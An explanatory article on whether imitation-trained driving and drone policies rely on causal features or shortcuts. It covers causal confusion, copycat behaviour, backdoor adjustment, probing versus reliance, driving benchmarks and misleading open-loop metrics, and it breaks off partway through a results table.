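# Testing whether driving and drone policies rely on causes or on shortcuts

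## What does it mean for a policy to rely on a cause rather than a shortcut?

A policy is the rule a self-driving car or autonomous drone uses to turn sensor readings into movement. In most recent systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and other measurements and outputs a steering angle, a speed or a short planned path. The network is trained, often on recordings of an expert driver or pilot, and it can learn to produce the correct action based on something other than what makes that action correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. In driving, the word usually refers more narrowly to an input feature that predicts the right action in the training data but, unlike a causal feature, does not determine it.

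A car travelling at 9 metres per second towards a vehicle stopped in its lane should brake. To train a network to do this by behavioural cloning, engineers record an expert driving many such approaches and train the network to predict the expert's action from each recorded moment.

Researchers can then test the network in two ways. In an open-loop test, a program compares the network's action with the expert's recorded action, and the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the network's action moves the car and so affects the next image. If the network brakes half a second late, the car gets closer to the stopped vehicle than the expert ever did, and the network must act in a situation that isn't in the recordings. This difference between the situations in training and in use is called distribution shift, and in a closed loop the policy's own mistakes cause some of it.

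A shortcut does little harm until conditions shift from those in training. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two networks are trained on the same drives. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the network without the dashboard drives better on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the light stays off until the brake is applied. De Haan and colleagues also produced the same failure in video games and control tasks.

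### Three meanings of "causal"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using the word "causal" in three different senses. Saying that a stopped vehicle causes braking may mean that the expert braked because they saw it. It may mean that braking is correct, whatever the expert was thinking, because the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. Or it may mean that removing the vehicle from the input changes the network's output.

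The expert's reasons usually match the requirements of the task, but not always. A driver may brake for a siren that no camera records, or for a shadow that looked like a dog. A policy trained to imitate that driver cannot detect the siren, and it may copy the mistake about the shadow. Nobody has a full list of a human driver's reasons, so de Haan and colleagues treat the expert's causes as an unknown subset of the variables in the scene. A simulated expert's reasons can be read from its code. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), for example, studies PlanT 2.0, a planning network trained on data from a rule-based driver. That driver predicts collisions from a simple model of vehicle motion and sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. These rules are still only a programmer's view of what good driving requires.

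A shortcut influences the network's actions but not the expert's. The dashboard light never caused the expert to brake and doesn't make braking correct, but switching it on in the input would make the cloned network brake. An experiment can therefore prove that a feature changes the network's output without showing that the feature is a good reason for the action.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present *CADET*, a method for auditing planners after training. They generated 400 simple driving scenes and wrote a deliberately faulty mock planner that tended to brake when a mailbox was present. They then removed each object in turn and measured how much the plan changed, on a scale where the most influential object scores 1. Mailboxes averaged 0.84, higher than vehicles in the car's path or cutting into it (0.76) and pedestrians (0.74). Treating the most influential objects as the causes of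 good driving would therefore wrongly put mailboxes first.

To separate the two, Guo and colleagues needed a standard from outside the network. They scored each object on whether it overlaps the corridor the car will drive through, how soon it could collide with the car, and what class of object it is. Pedestrians averaged 0.82 on this score and mailboxes 0.06. The score works well for other road users but would work badly for a red traffic light, which is beside or above the road and won't collide with the car but is still a reason to brake. Any such standard is a claim about the task, so researchers have to justify it.

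The same feature can also be a cause for one part of the action and a shortcut for another. The car's own speed should determine how hard it brakes for the stopped vehicle, but it is not a reason to leave the brake off. This is one reason why deleting speed from the input is not an obvious fix.

### Observing a scene and setting it

Statisticians use structural causal models to distinguish features that cause an action from features that only accompany it. Such a model consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and a function that computes each variable from its causes and random noise. The model in *CADET* has three main variables: the context C (weather, road layout, traffic density, and how the data was collected), the scene S as the car's perception system represents it, and the action or planned path Y. Arrows run from C to S, from C to Y, and from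 S to Y. Because C affects both S and Y, it is a confounder, meaning that it can make a feature of the scene correlate with an action even when the feature has no effect on the action.

P(Y | S) is the probability of the action Y among recordings in which the scene was S, while P(Y | do(S)) is its probability if somebody set the scene to S. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes fall disproportionately in a particular season, so the slipperiness of the pavement on those days reflects both the sprinkler and that season's rain. Setting the sprinkler by hand removes the season's influence on its running time. The seasons then keep their ordinary frequencies whatever the running time, so differences in slipperiness between running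 times are due to the sprinkler.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be in driving. Suppose half the recordings come from residential streets and half from main roads. On residential streets a mailbox is in view 80% of the time, and the expert brakes 60% of the time because vehicles often stop there. On main roads the figures are 20% and 10%. The expert pays no attention to mailboxes. Among recordings with a mailbox, four in five come from residential streets, so

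P(brake | mailbox) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Without a mailbox the same sum gives 0.20. A network that had only this feature to go on would do well to brake two and a half times as often when it was present. Now place mailboxes by hand, regardless of the street. The standard correction, which statisticians call backdoor adjustment, averages over contexts at their ordinary frequencies:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) P(C = c).

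This comes to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 with a mailbox and also 0.35 without one, so the whole gap of 30 percentage points came from the street.

The formula requires data on the context. Weather is easy to label, but a bias in how a company chose its routes may not be recorded, and averaging cannot correct for an unrecorded context. Papers also differ on what the confounder is in the brake-light example. De Haan and colleagues identify it as the previous state and action, which affect both the current image and the current action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies it as the road hazard, a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and also turns on the light. A log of past states and actions would capture the first confounder, but the second requires a record of the hazard itself.

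A finished network is easier to question than a set of recordings, since one can run it twice. Guo and colleagues define reliance this way. Let Q be the list of objects and map elements that the network has detected, e the car's own state, and f(Q, e) the path the network plans. Replace object i with a blank, leave everything else alone, and call the new path f₋ᵢ(Q, e). The network's reliance on object i is

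rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖,

the distance between the two plans. Some policies produce a spread of possible paths instead of a single one. For these, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, compare the whole distribution of paths with and without a hazard, and call the difference the hazard's action authority.

Measurements of reliance in this sense can be noisy and can miss real effects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that PlanT 2.0's plan can change when the same objects are input in a different order. They therefore count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average, the 99th percentiles of that noise. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second without altering its path would not count. Removing one object at a time also misses redundancy.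 If two vehicles block the lane one behind the other, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged, although the policy responds to the pair. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related gap for shortcuts that depend slightly on each of many objects. A blanked input may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change in the plan comes from that unfamiliarity.

### Available, highlighted, relied on

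Whether a policy relies on a feature is a separate question from whether the feature is available inside the network and whether a saliency or attention map highlights it, though people often confuse the three. A feature is available if it can be recovered from the network's internal activity. Researchers usually check this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from that activity. Saliency and attention maps are pictures that mark parts of the input as important according to some formula. A car may not brake for a stopped vehicle even if a probe finds the vehicle or a map highlights it, and a very small invented policy is enough to show why.

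Suppose the policy plans its speed from two inputs, an image patch showing the lane ahead and the car's current speed. It combines them by attention, the operation in which a transformer network transforms each input and then takes a weighted sum. The lane patch always gets weight 0.7 and the speed gets 0.3. A current speed of 9 metres per second transforms to 30. The lane patch transforms to −0.1 if a stopped vehicle is in it and to 0 if the lane is clear. With the vehicle there, the planned speed is

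0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 30 = 8.93 metres per second.

Suppose also that one of the numbers representing the lane patch, before the transformation, is 0.9 when a vehicle is present and 0.1 when the lane is clear. A probe that checks whether this number exceeds 0.5 is always right, so information about the vehicle is available to the policy. An attention map also highlights the vehicle, because the lane patch has the larger weight, 0.7. Yet removing the vehicle raises the planned speed by only 0.07 metres per second, to 9.00, even though the right plan with the vehicle there was to stop. Halving the car's current speed while the vehicle is still there lowers the planned speed to 4.43. The policy therefore relies on the car's own speed and hardly at all on the vehicle.

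Real attention layers work by the same arithmetic. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a large weight on a transformed vector of near-zero length adds almost nothing to the output. They found this in the language model BERT, where separators and punctuation marks receive large weights but contribute little.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and compared what a probe could read at each layer with what happened when they copied internal activity from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying flipped the answer. So a probe can succeed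 where the activity it reads doesn't affect the answer and do poorly where it does, at least in a small network that counts black shapes on a grid. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Disabling internal features that only the probe relied on changed far fewer answers than disabling features that both the probe and the model's output relied on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target. For example, a probe for stopped vehicles might actually detect red tail lights, in which case the probe itself would rely on a shortcut.

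Driving studies provide comparable evidence. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used attention to pick out one object as relevant to PlanT 2.0's plan on straight single-lane roads. Removing that object meaningfully changed the plan in only 27.9% of cases. Cercola and colleagues measured availability and action authority separately in a driving model that reasons in words. They found hazards that a probe could detect almost perfectly but that changed the plan too little.

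### CARLA and Bench2Drive

Much of this work happens in simulation, because nobody can replay the same second of real traffic with a stopped vehicle removed. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator for developing and testing urban driving systems. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations such as a vehicle cutting in or an obstacle in the lane. Its driving score is the percentage of each route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction and averaged over the routes. Its success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in the time allowed without breaking the rules.

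In an example from Jia and colleagues, a car that completes 90% of a route gets a driving score of 90 with no violations, 63 after running one red light and 44.1 after running two. The success rate is stricter, since one violation fails the route. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the planner PLUTO has a driving score of 64.74 and a success rate of 35.91%, while HiP-AD, a stronger system that works from camera images, reaches 86.77 and 69.09%.

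Scores are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* use a different penalty formula, under which the car that ran two red lights would keep 50 points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two protocols that also treat slow driving differently. One multiplies a penalty for it into the driving score, while the other reports it separately as efficiency, so the same model gets a higher driving score under the second.

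Both measures record only what the car did, so a policy that brakes for mailboxes can get a perfect score on every route where a mailbox happens to be near the stopped vehicle.

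## Why do policies trained by imitation learn shortcuts?

Behavioural cloning rewards a network for predicting what the expert did, whatever the prediction is based on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its average error over the recordings. For a choice between separate actions, the error at moment t is usually

−log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where oₜ is the network's input, aₜ is the expert's action, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the network gave to that action. The expert's reasons appear nowhere in this formula. If mailboxes help to predict braking, a network that responds to mailboxes has a lower error than one that ignores them.

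For most of a drive, the expert's previous action is the best single predictor of the next one. Drivers hold a pedal for seconds at a time while cameras record many frames per second, so consecutive actions are nearly identical. Even if engineers leave the previous action out of the input, the network can often infer it, because two consecutive images show whether the car is slowing down.

Copying the previous action works as long as the expert supplies that action. Once the network drives, it copies its own previous action, so a mistake becomes part of the next input and makes the network more likely to repeat it.

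### A car that never starts again

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a car waiting at a red light to illustrate how a policy can learn to copy the last action. To take an invented example, suppose an expert brakes half the time and accelerates the other half, and repeats the last action in 98% of frames. A policy that copies the last action would predict 98% of the expert's actions correctly. A policy that watches the traffic light and the other vehicles, but misreads them in 4% of frames, would score 96%. Choosing the policy with the higher accuracy on recorded data would therefore select the one that copies.

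If the copier controls a car stopped at the red light, the car never starts. Its last action was to brake, so it keeps braking even after the light turns green. The 2% of frames it got wrong in the recording were exactly those in which the expert changed actions.

Copying the previous action removes 86% of the training error. A network with no information gives each action a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69, while a network that gives the previous action a probability of 0.98 has an average error of 0.10. Information about traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles can only reduce the error that remains. With enough data, the network should still learn to use the traffic light, because the light explains the changes that copying misses. But only one frame in fifty provides evidence for this, and a network can also fit those few frames by memorising incidental details.

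Choosing actions at random according to the network's probabilities would get the car moving but wouldn't fix the problem. With a 2% chance of accelerating in each frame, the car would start after 50 frames on average, whether the light was red or green.

### More information, worse driving

In the brake-light thought experiment, the network that could see the dashboard drove worse than the one that could not. De Haan and colleagues took this as the telltale sign of causal confusion, since extra information should not normally hurt performance. They looked for it in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

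For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations under two conditions. In one, the input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit drawn on the game screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the digit predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

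These experiments show that the failure can happen, but the researchers planted the misleading input themselves. De Haan and colleagues cited a more natural case from Wang and colleagues, who tested two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That network had the lower prediction error on held-out recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but when driving it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also collided more often (6.49 times against 3.38), although collisions varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence by itself.

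Statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to identify the expert's real reasons. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input in MountainCar carried about the expert's action. The two real causes, the car's position and velocity, carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, while the previous action carried 0.654, more than position did. The usual next step is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known, and here all three fell below 0.03 bits. The game's physics determines the car's position and velocity from the previous state and action, so they add almost no further information. A standard causal discovery algorithm would therefore find that none of these inputs caused the expert's action.

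De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to experiments. With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained a single network to act under any of them:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G).

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of zeros and ones that determines which inputs the network can use. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero in G sets the corresponding input to zero. G changed at random during training.

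They then searched for the best G in two ways. One was to let the network act with different settings of G and record the total reward. The other was to ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions varied most between settings. Trying all 2ⁿ settings would take too long, so they fitted a weight to each input based on how the results changed when the network could use it.

Searching by reward closed most of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In both, the chosen G kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. This is direct evidence of what the policy relies on, because a blanked input cannot affect its action.

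The established remedy for distribution shift is DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner gets into. DAgger also discourages the learner from copying its previous action. If the learner is still braking at a green light, the expert labels that situation "accelerate", so the previous action is no longer a reliable guide. But DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

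The targeted search requires each input to stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after expert queries dropped from −140 to −165. To meet this requirement in the Atari games, they first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policy then matched a policy that used the same compression but had never seen the digit. Querying the expert did not work in the Atari games. A street contains far more than 50 separate factors, and a real car cannot safely try out wrong explanations. De Haan and colleagues describe their tests as simpler, synthetic versions of the natural problem.

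### Inertia and copycats

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon described the driving version of the problem, which they called the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so a cloned policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. In CARLA, such policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again. As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that its visual features would have to encode how fast the car should be going.

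Wen and colleagues looked for the same copying outside driving, in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the velocities and gave each policy the two latest observations, from which it could infer its last action. To measure copying, they trained a small separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert, and in Hopper the prediction error was eight times lower. The tasks in which the clones had become most predictable were also those in which they received the smallest share of the expert's reward. This suggests that the clones were not more predictable only because they smoothed over small variations in the expert's movements. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for a running robot never started moving from rest.

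Their remedy was to remove the previous action from the network's internal features. An encoder turns recent observations into features eₜ, and a decoder F predicts the expert's action aₜ from them. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁. The encoder and decoder are trained to minimise

error of F(eₜ) − α × error of D(eₜ, aₜ) + λ × information in eₜ,

while D is trained to reduce its own error. The constants α and λ set how much the second and third terms count. D also receives the correct current action aₜ, and this detail matters. Because aₜ and aₜ₋₁ are so similar, a network that erased everything about aₜ₋₁ would erase most of what it needs to predict aₜ. Once D already has aₜ, the encoder gains only by removing information about the previous action that the current one does not share.

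The full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 in the two-legged walker, where the expert earned 2,428. In Humanoid, it raised the average reward from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963.

To check whether the shortcut was gone, Wen and colleagues also trained a new network in Hopper to recover the previous action from the policy's features and the current action. Its squared error was 0.00038 with an ordinary clone. With a policy trained using the adversary but not the information penalty, the error was 0.00597, no better than the 0.00500 obtained from the current action alone. Failure to recover the previous action is good evidence that a policy doesn't rely on it, provided the new network is strong enough to find it when the features contain it. The policy trained with the adversary was over ten times worse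 than the ordinary clone at predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward. The researchers had not yet found a significant improvement in tasks with camera images, which are closer to driving.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) studied causal confusion in policies that take images as input, starting with a test in Pong. A policy trained on ordinary screens did poorly when the score display was masked, because it had been using the score to predict the expert's actions. A policy trained with the score masked also played well on ordinary screens.

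The proposed method, OREO, groups parts of an image that look alike, such as the pieces of a paddle or of the background. During training it hides each group at random with probability one half, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one object. On 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of a human player's. The median rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles.

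The researchers acknowledge that OREO spreads a policy's attention over all objects without working out which ones are causes. A policy trained this way may rely less on the score in Pong, but OREO doesn't teach it to attend more to a pedestrian than to a mailbox. The evidence that OREO changed what the network used is mainly pictures of the network's internal activity, in which approaching cars stand out more. This is weaker evidence than the masking test in Pong, which the researchers ran on ordinary cloned policies.

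### When the expert sees more than the learner

All of these repairs require the expert's real reason for acting to be in the learner's input, and it is often missing. Many driving policies learn from a program that reads the simulator's internal state, including the exact position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian. If a pedestrian is walking behind a parked van, the program brakes, but the learner's camera shows only the van. To fit that recording, the network must connect braking with something in its input, such as parked vans or its own falling speed.

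In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested how much this mismatch matters in CARLA. They limited what PDM-Lite, a widely used rule-based expert, could react to. The modified expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, taking darkness and weather into account, and stops only for traffic lights that the camera can see. It also drives as if its measurements were less exact. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning.

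They then trained the same network, TransFuser v5, on equal amounts of data from the original expert and the modified one. With the modified expert's data, the driving score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of about two kilometres each, and from 83.56 to 84.94 on Bench2Drive's much shorter routes. Infractions have more time to accumulate on a long route, which probably explains much of the difference between the two gains. The two experts' own driving scores were nearly the same, so better driving by the teacher, as measured by that score, does not explain the students' improvement.

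The 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 supports the idea that a student learns poorly from expert actions whose reasons it cannot observe, but the gain combines this effect with that of a more cautious expert. A student that copies a cautious driver may crash less even if it understands the scene no better.

Nguyen and colleagues found another shortcut in the navigation input. CARLA gives the policy a target point, a coordinate further along the route, to show which way to go. In the recordings the expert nearly always heads towards this point, so the policy can predict the expert's path well by steering towards it. When the point was in the next lane, TransFuser v5 turned sharply towards it and ignored the traffic. It did the same when the point was inside an obstacle.

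Earlier work attributed this habit to weak perception. Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted when perception was strong, and traced it to two design choices. First, the network received only one target point, which does not specify how to get there, for instance when to change lanes. Second, it received the point very late, in a small final component with little capacity to combine it with the scene. Removing that component and feeding in the point alongside the scene features raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.05 to 40.70. Supplying the previous, current and next target points raised it further to 42.13.

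As the policy improved, the car left its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the target point after drifting off. The shortcut had made up for a skill the policy lacked, since its training data contained almost no examples of a car returning to its route. The increase in these errors is also some of the best evidence that the policy relied less on the target point, which a higher score alone would not have shown.

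With more data and more sensors, the resulting policy, TransFuser v6, reached a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive. But on 12-kilometre routes in a town absent from its training data, it scored only 4.04 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score. It scored 14.65 when the training data included the town, and PDM-Lite scored 58.50.

### Changing the targets

*LEAD* changes the expert so that its actions depend on things the learner can see. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) change the recorded path instead. They argue that human and expert paths contain variation with no visible cause, such as personal style or small steering errors, and that a network trained on these paths will learn to predict this variation from whatever correlates with it.

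The method changes the training targets in three ways. It replaces each point of the expert's path with the nearest point on the centre line of the correct lane, if one is close enough. It trains the network to choose explicitly between the current lane and its neighbours. It also penalises planned paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. The centre lines and predictions come from the network's own perception, so the method assumes that this perception is accurate. It also assumes that the middle of the lane is the right place to drive.

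On Bench2Drive, Huang and colleagues' network had a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64%, compared with 42.35 and 15.00% for VAD-Base, the planner they modelled it on. In a more controlled comparison, adding the new targets to their own network raised its average success rate on merging and overtaking from 14.89% to 54.17%. A version trained without imitating the expert's path still reached 33.40%.

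These are large gains in closed-loop driving scores, but Huang and colleagues did not remove a vehicle or alter the car's speed to see whether the new targets changed what the plan depended on. The targets may also not discourage copying. Each replacement point is the one nearest to where the expert was at that moment, so the new path still records when the expert sped up and slowed down. A network could learn better steering from the centre lines and still predict its speed from its own recent motion. The penalty for overlapping paths discourages this only when the network predicts a collision.

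### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Engineers who can't change the expert or the recordings may still be able to correct for a hidden cause statistically. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider an expert who responds to the current state S and to a hidden condition U from the moment before, which in their driving example is the grip of the road. The learner has S and a noisy measurement W of U, such as a wheel-slip reading.

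Suppose that roads are icy on 10% of trips (the numbers here are invented) and that, at a certain low speed and distance, the expert brakes early only on ice. People in the training city drive slowly on ice, so 60% of the recordings at that speed come from icy roads. A cloned policy learns to brake early at that speed, in effect using low speed as a sign of ice. In a city where heavy traffic keeps everyone slow, it also brakes early on dry roads.

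Bo and Ghassami aim for a different policy, one that does what the expert would do most often if somebody set the state to S and left the hidden condition at its ordinary frequency. This is an intervention on the observed state, like the do-operation on a scene. In the example, ice is present 10% of the time under this intervention, so the policy does not brake early.

Backdoor adjustment would need a record of the hidden condition. Bo and Ghassami instead use two stand-ins for it, the noisy measurement W and the previous state Z. If all the variables fall into a limited number of categories, the probabilities of the expert's actions when the state is set to s are

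P(A | do(S = s)) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W).

The first two terms are tables of conditional probabilities. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives how the action varies with the hidden condition, with W standing in for that condition. The last term then averages the result over the ordinary frequencies of W.

This works only if both stand-ins carry enough information to distinguish all the hidden conditions. The error in W must not depend on the car's state, so a slip sensor that gets less accurate at high speed would not qualify. The previous state must affect the expert's action only through the current state and the hidden condition.

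Bo and Ghassami tested the method on simulated data and on intensive-care records with real vital signs and simulated treatment decisions, but not on driving. They changed either the measurement errors or the relation between hidden and observed conditions, and compared each policy's choices with the expert's. The cloned policies made more errors after the change that affected the correlation they depended on, while the new policy remained stable. This is better evidence of what a policy relies on than a higher score under unchanged conditions, because each change breaks a known correlation. Part of the result follows from the design, since the final policy does not receive W and so cannot respond to errors in it.

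That stability also makes the policy brake too late on the 10% of trips with ice, because the policy does what the expert would do most often across all road conditions. If the car has a good grip sensor, the policy would do better to use it.

### Subtracting the context

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied backdoor adjustment inside VAD-tiny, a small version of the driving planner VAD. VAD represents each road user and map element as a list of numbers. They first ran a trained VAD over all the training data and grouped these lists into 19 typical patterns: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for the movements of other road users. The patterns stand for the driving context. They then trained a new planner that estimates how much of each feature the context explains and subtracts that part before planning.

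The method therefore intervenes on the network's internal features and relies on the assumption that these 19 patterns capture whatever misleads the planner. In the supplement to *CausalVAD*, Tang and colleagues call it "a tractable approximation" of backdoor adjustment and say it does not prove that the causal effect can be recovered. They assume that each feature is the sum of a causal part and a context part, and that averaging over contexts before the network converts its scores into probabilities gives nearly the same answer as averaging afterwards.

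The derivation has a gap even if both assumptions hold. It gives the same expression, the causal part plus the average context part, for the properly adjusted prediction and for an ordinary network's output. Taken literally, this means the ordinary network needs no correction. The method as built makes more sense, because the amount it subtracts depends on the scene. But a learned component determines what counts as misleading context, and it is trained on the same error that rewarded shortcuts in the first place. It might, for example, remove a pattern for braking vehicles that the planner should respond to.

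On nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, CausalVAD's planned paths were on average 0.54 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny. Its collision rate was 0.11%, compared with 0.44% for VAD-tiny. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also tested reliance on a suspected shortcut, by giving both planners false readings of the car's own velocity on nuScenes and in closed loop on Bench2Drive.

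| Velocity reading | nuScenes error, VAD-tiny (m) | nuScenes error, CausalVAD (m) | Bench2Drive driving score, VAD-tiny | Bench2Drive driving score, CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Half | 3.80 | 2.84 | 39.21 | 45.14 |
| One and a half times | 4.08 | 3.26 | 20.95 | 28.10 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 | 12.09 | 18.05 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 | 2.91 | 6.49 |

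Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD depends less on its own velocity than the other planner, and their zero-velocity test supports this. Reliance is how far the plan moves when the velocity input changes, and the errors in the table give a rough range for that. The other planner's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, so its plan must have moved by between 6.20 and 7.68 metres on average, the difference and the sum of the two errors. For CausalVAD the range is 4.26 to 5.34 metres. The ranges do not overlap, so reliance fell by between 14% and 45%, even though the error grew about ninefold for both planners. At 100 metres per second it fell much further. At half and one and a half times the true velocity, which are more realistic errors, the ranges overlap, so the averages do not show whether reliance fell.

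It is also unclear how the false velocity reaches the planner, since Tang and colleagues say their VAD-tiny baseline has no ego-status inputs (direct readings of the car's own motion). Speed is also a valid reason to brake harder, so relying on it less is not necessarily better. In another of their tests, random noise in the features for other road users disturbed CausalVAD's plan less than VAD-tiny's, but a planner that gave less weight to other vehicles would pass that test too.

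The closed-loop results give less support to the claim that CausalVAD relies less on shortcuts. When the velocity reading was set to zero, the driving score fell by 30.6 points for VAD-tiny and 31.8 for CausalVAD. When the reading was one and a half times the true velocity, both scores fell by about 21.8 points. CausalVAD scored higher than VAD-tiny at every setting, but false velocity readings lowered its score by about as much.

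## Why can scores on recorded driving hide a shortcut?

Tang and colleagues tested CausalVAD both on nuScenes recordings and in simulation. Tests on recordings are popular because they are cheap, give the same result every time and use real traffic. At each recorded moment, the planner outputs a path for the next few seconds. Displacement error, often called L2 error, is the average distance between the planned positions and the expert's:

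error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖.

Here p̂ₜ is the planned position at time step t, pₜ is the expert's recorded position, and T is the number of steps. The collision rate is the share of plans in which the car would overlap with another road user's recorded position.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test cannot measure whether errors accumulate, how other road users would respond, or whether the planner could recover from a mistake. Displacement error also penalises plans that differ from the expert's but are equally good. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

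### Extrapolating the current speed

Suppose a recording contains 100 moments when the car is travelling at 9 metres per second on a straight road. At 96 of them, the expert holds that speed for the next three seconds. At the other four, the expert is about to brake at 3 metres per second squared for a stopped vehicle.

A planner that simply continues at the current speed makes no error at the 96 moments. At the other four, it plans to travel 9, 18 and 27 metres after one, two and three seconds, while the expert travels 7.5, 12 and 13.5. The errors are 1.5, 6 and 13.5 metres, or 7 on average. Over all 100 moments, its error is

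(96 × 0 + 4 × 7) / 100 = 0.28 metres.

A second planner detects the stopped vehicle and brakes for it, but all its plans are off by 0.40 metres. Because of that error, it ranks below the planner that would drive into the vehicle.

The collision rate would expose the first planner at those four moments, but it becomes less useful once the expert starts to brake. One second later, the recorded car is travelling at 6 metres per second and slowing by 3 metres per second every second. A planner that receives this speed and deceleration can predict a stop in the right place without using any information about the vehicle ahead. The planner's input now includes the expert's reaction to that vehicle, so an open-loop test rewards the same copying that behavioural cloning encourages.

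### A planner with no cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed how well a shortcut can score on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They compared two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD-Base, with two planners that had no cameras. One kept going straight at the current speed. The other, a small network called Ego-MLP, received only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (its ego status) and a driving command such as "turn left". The researchers also ran UniAD and VAD-Base with and without ego status, and added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

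| Planner | Displacement error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Road-edge crossings at 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 15.7 |
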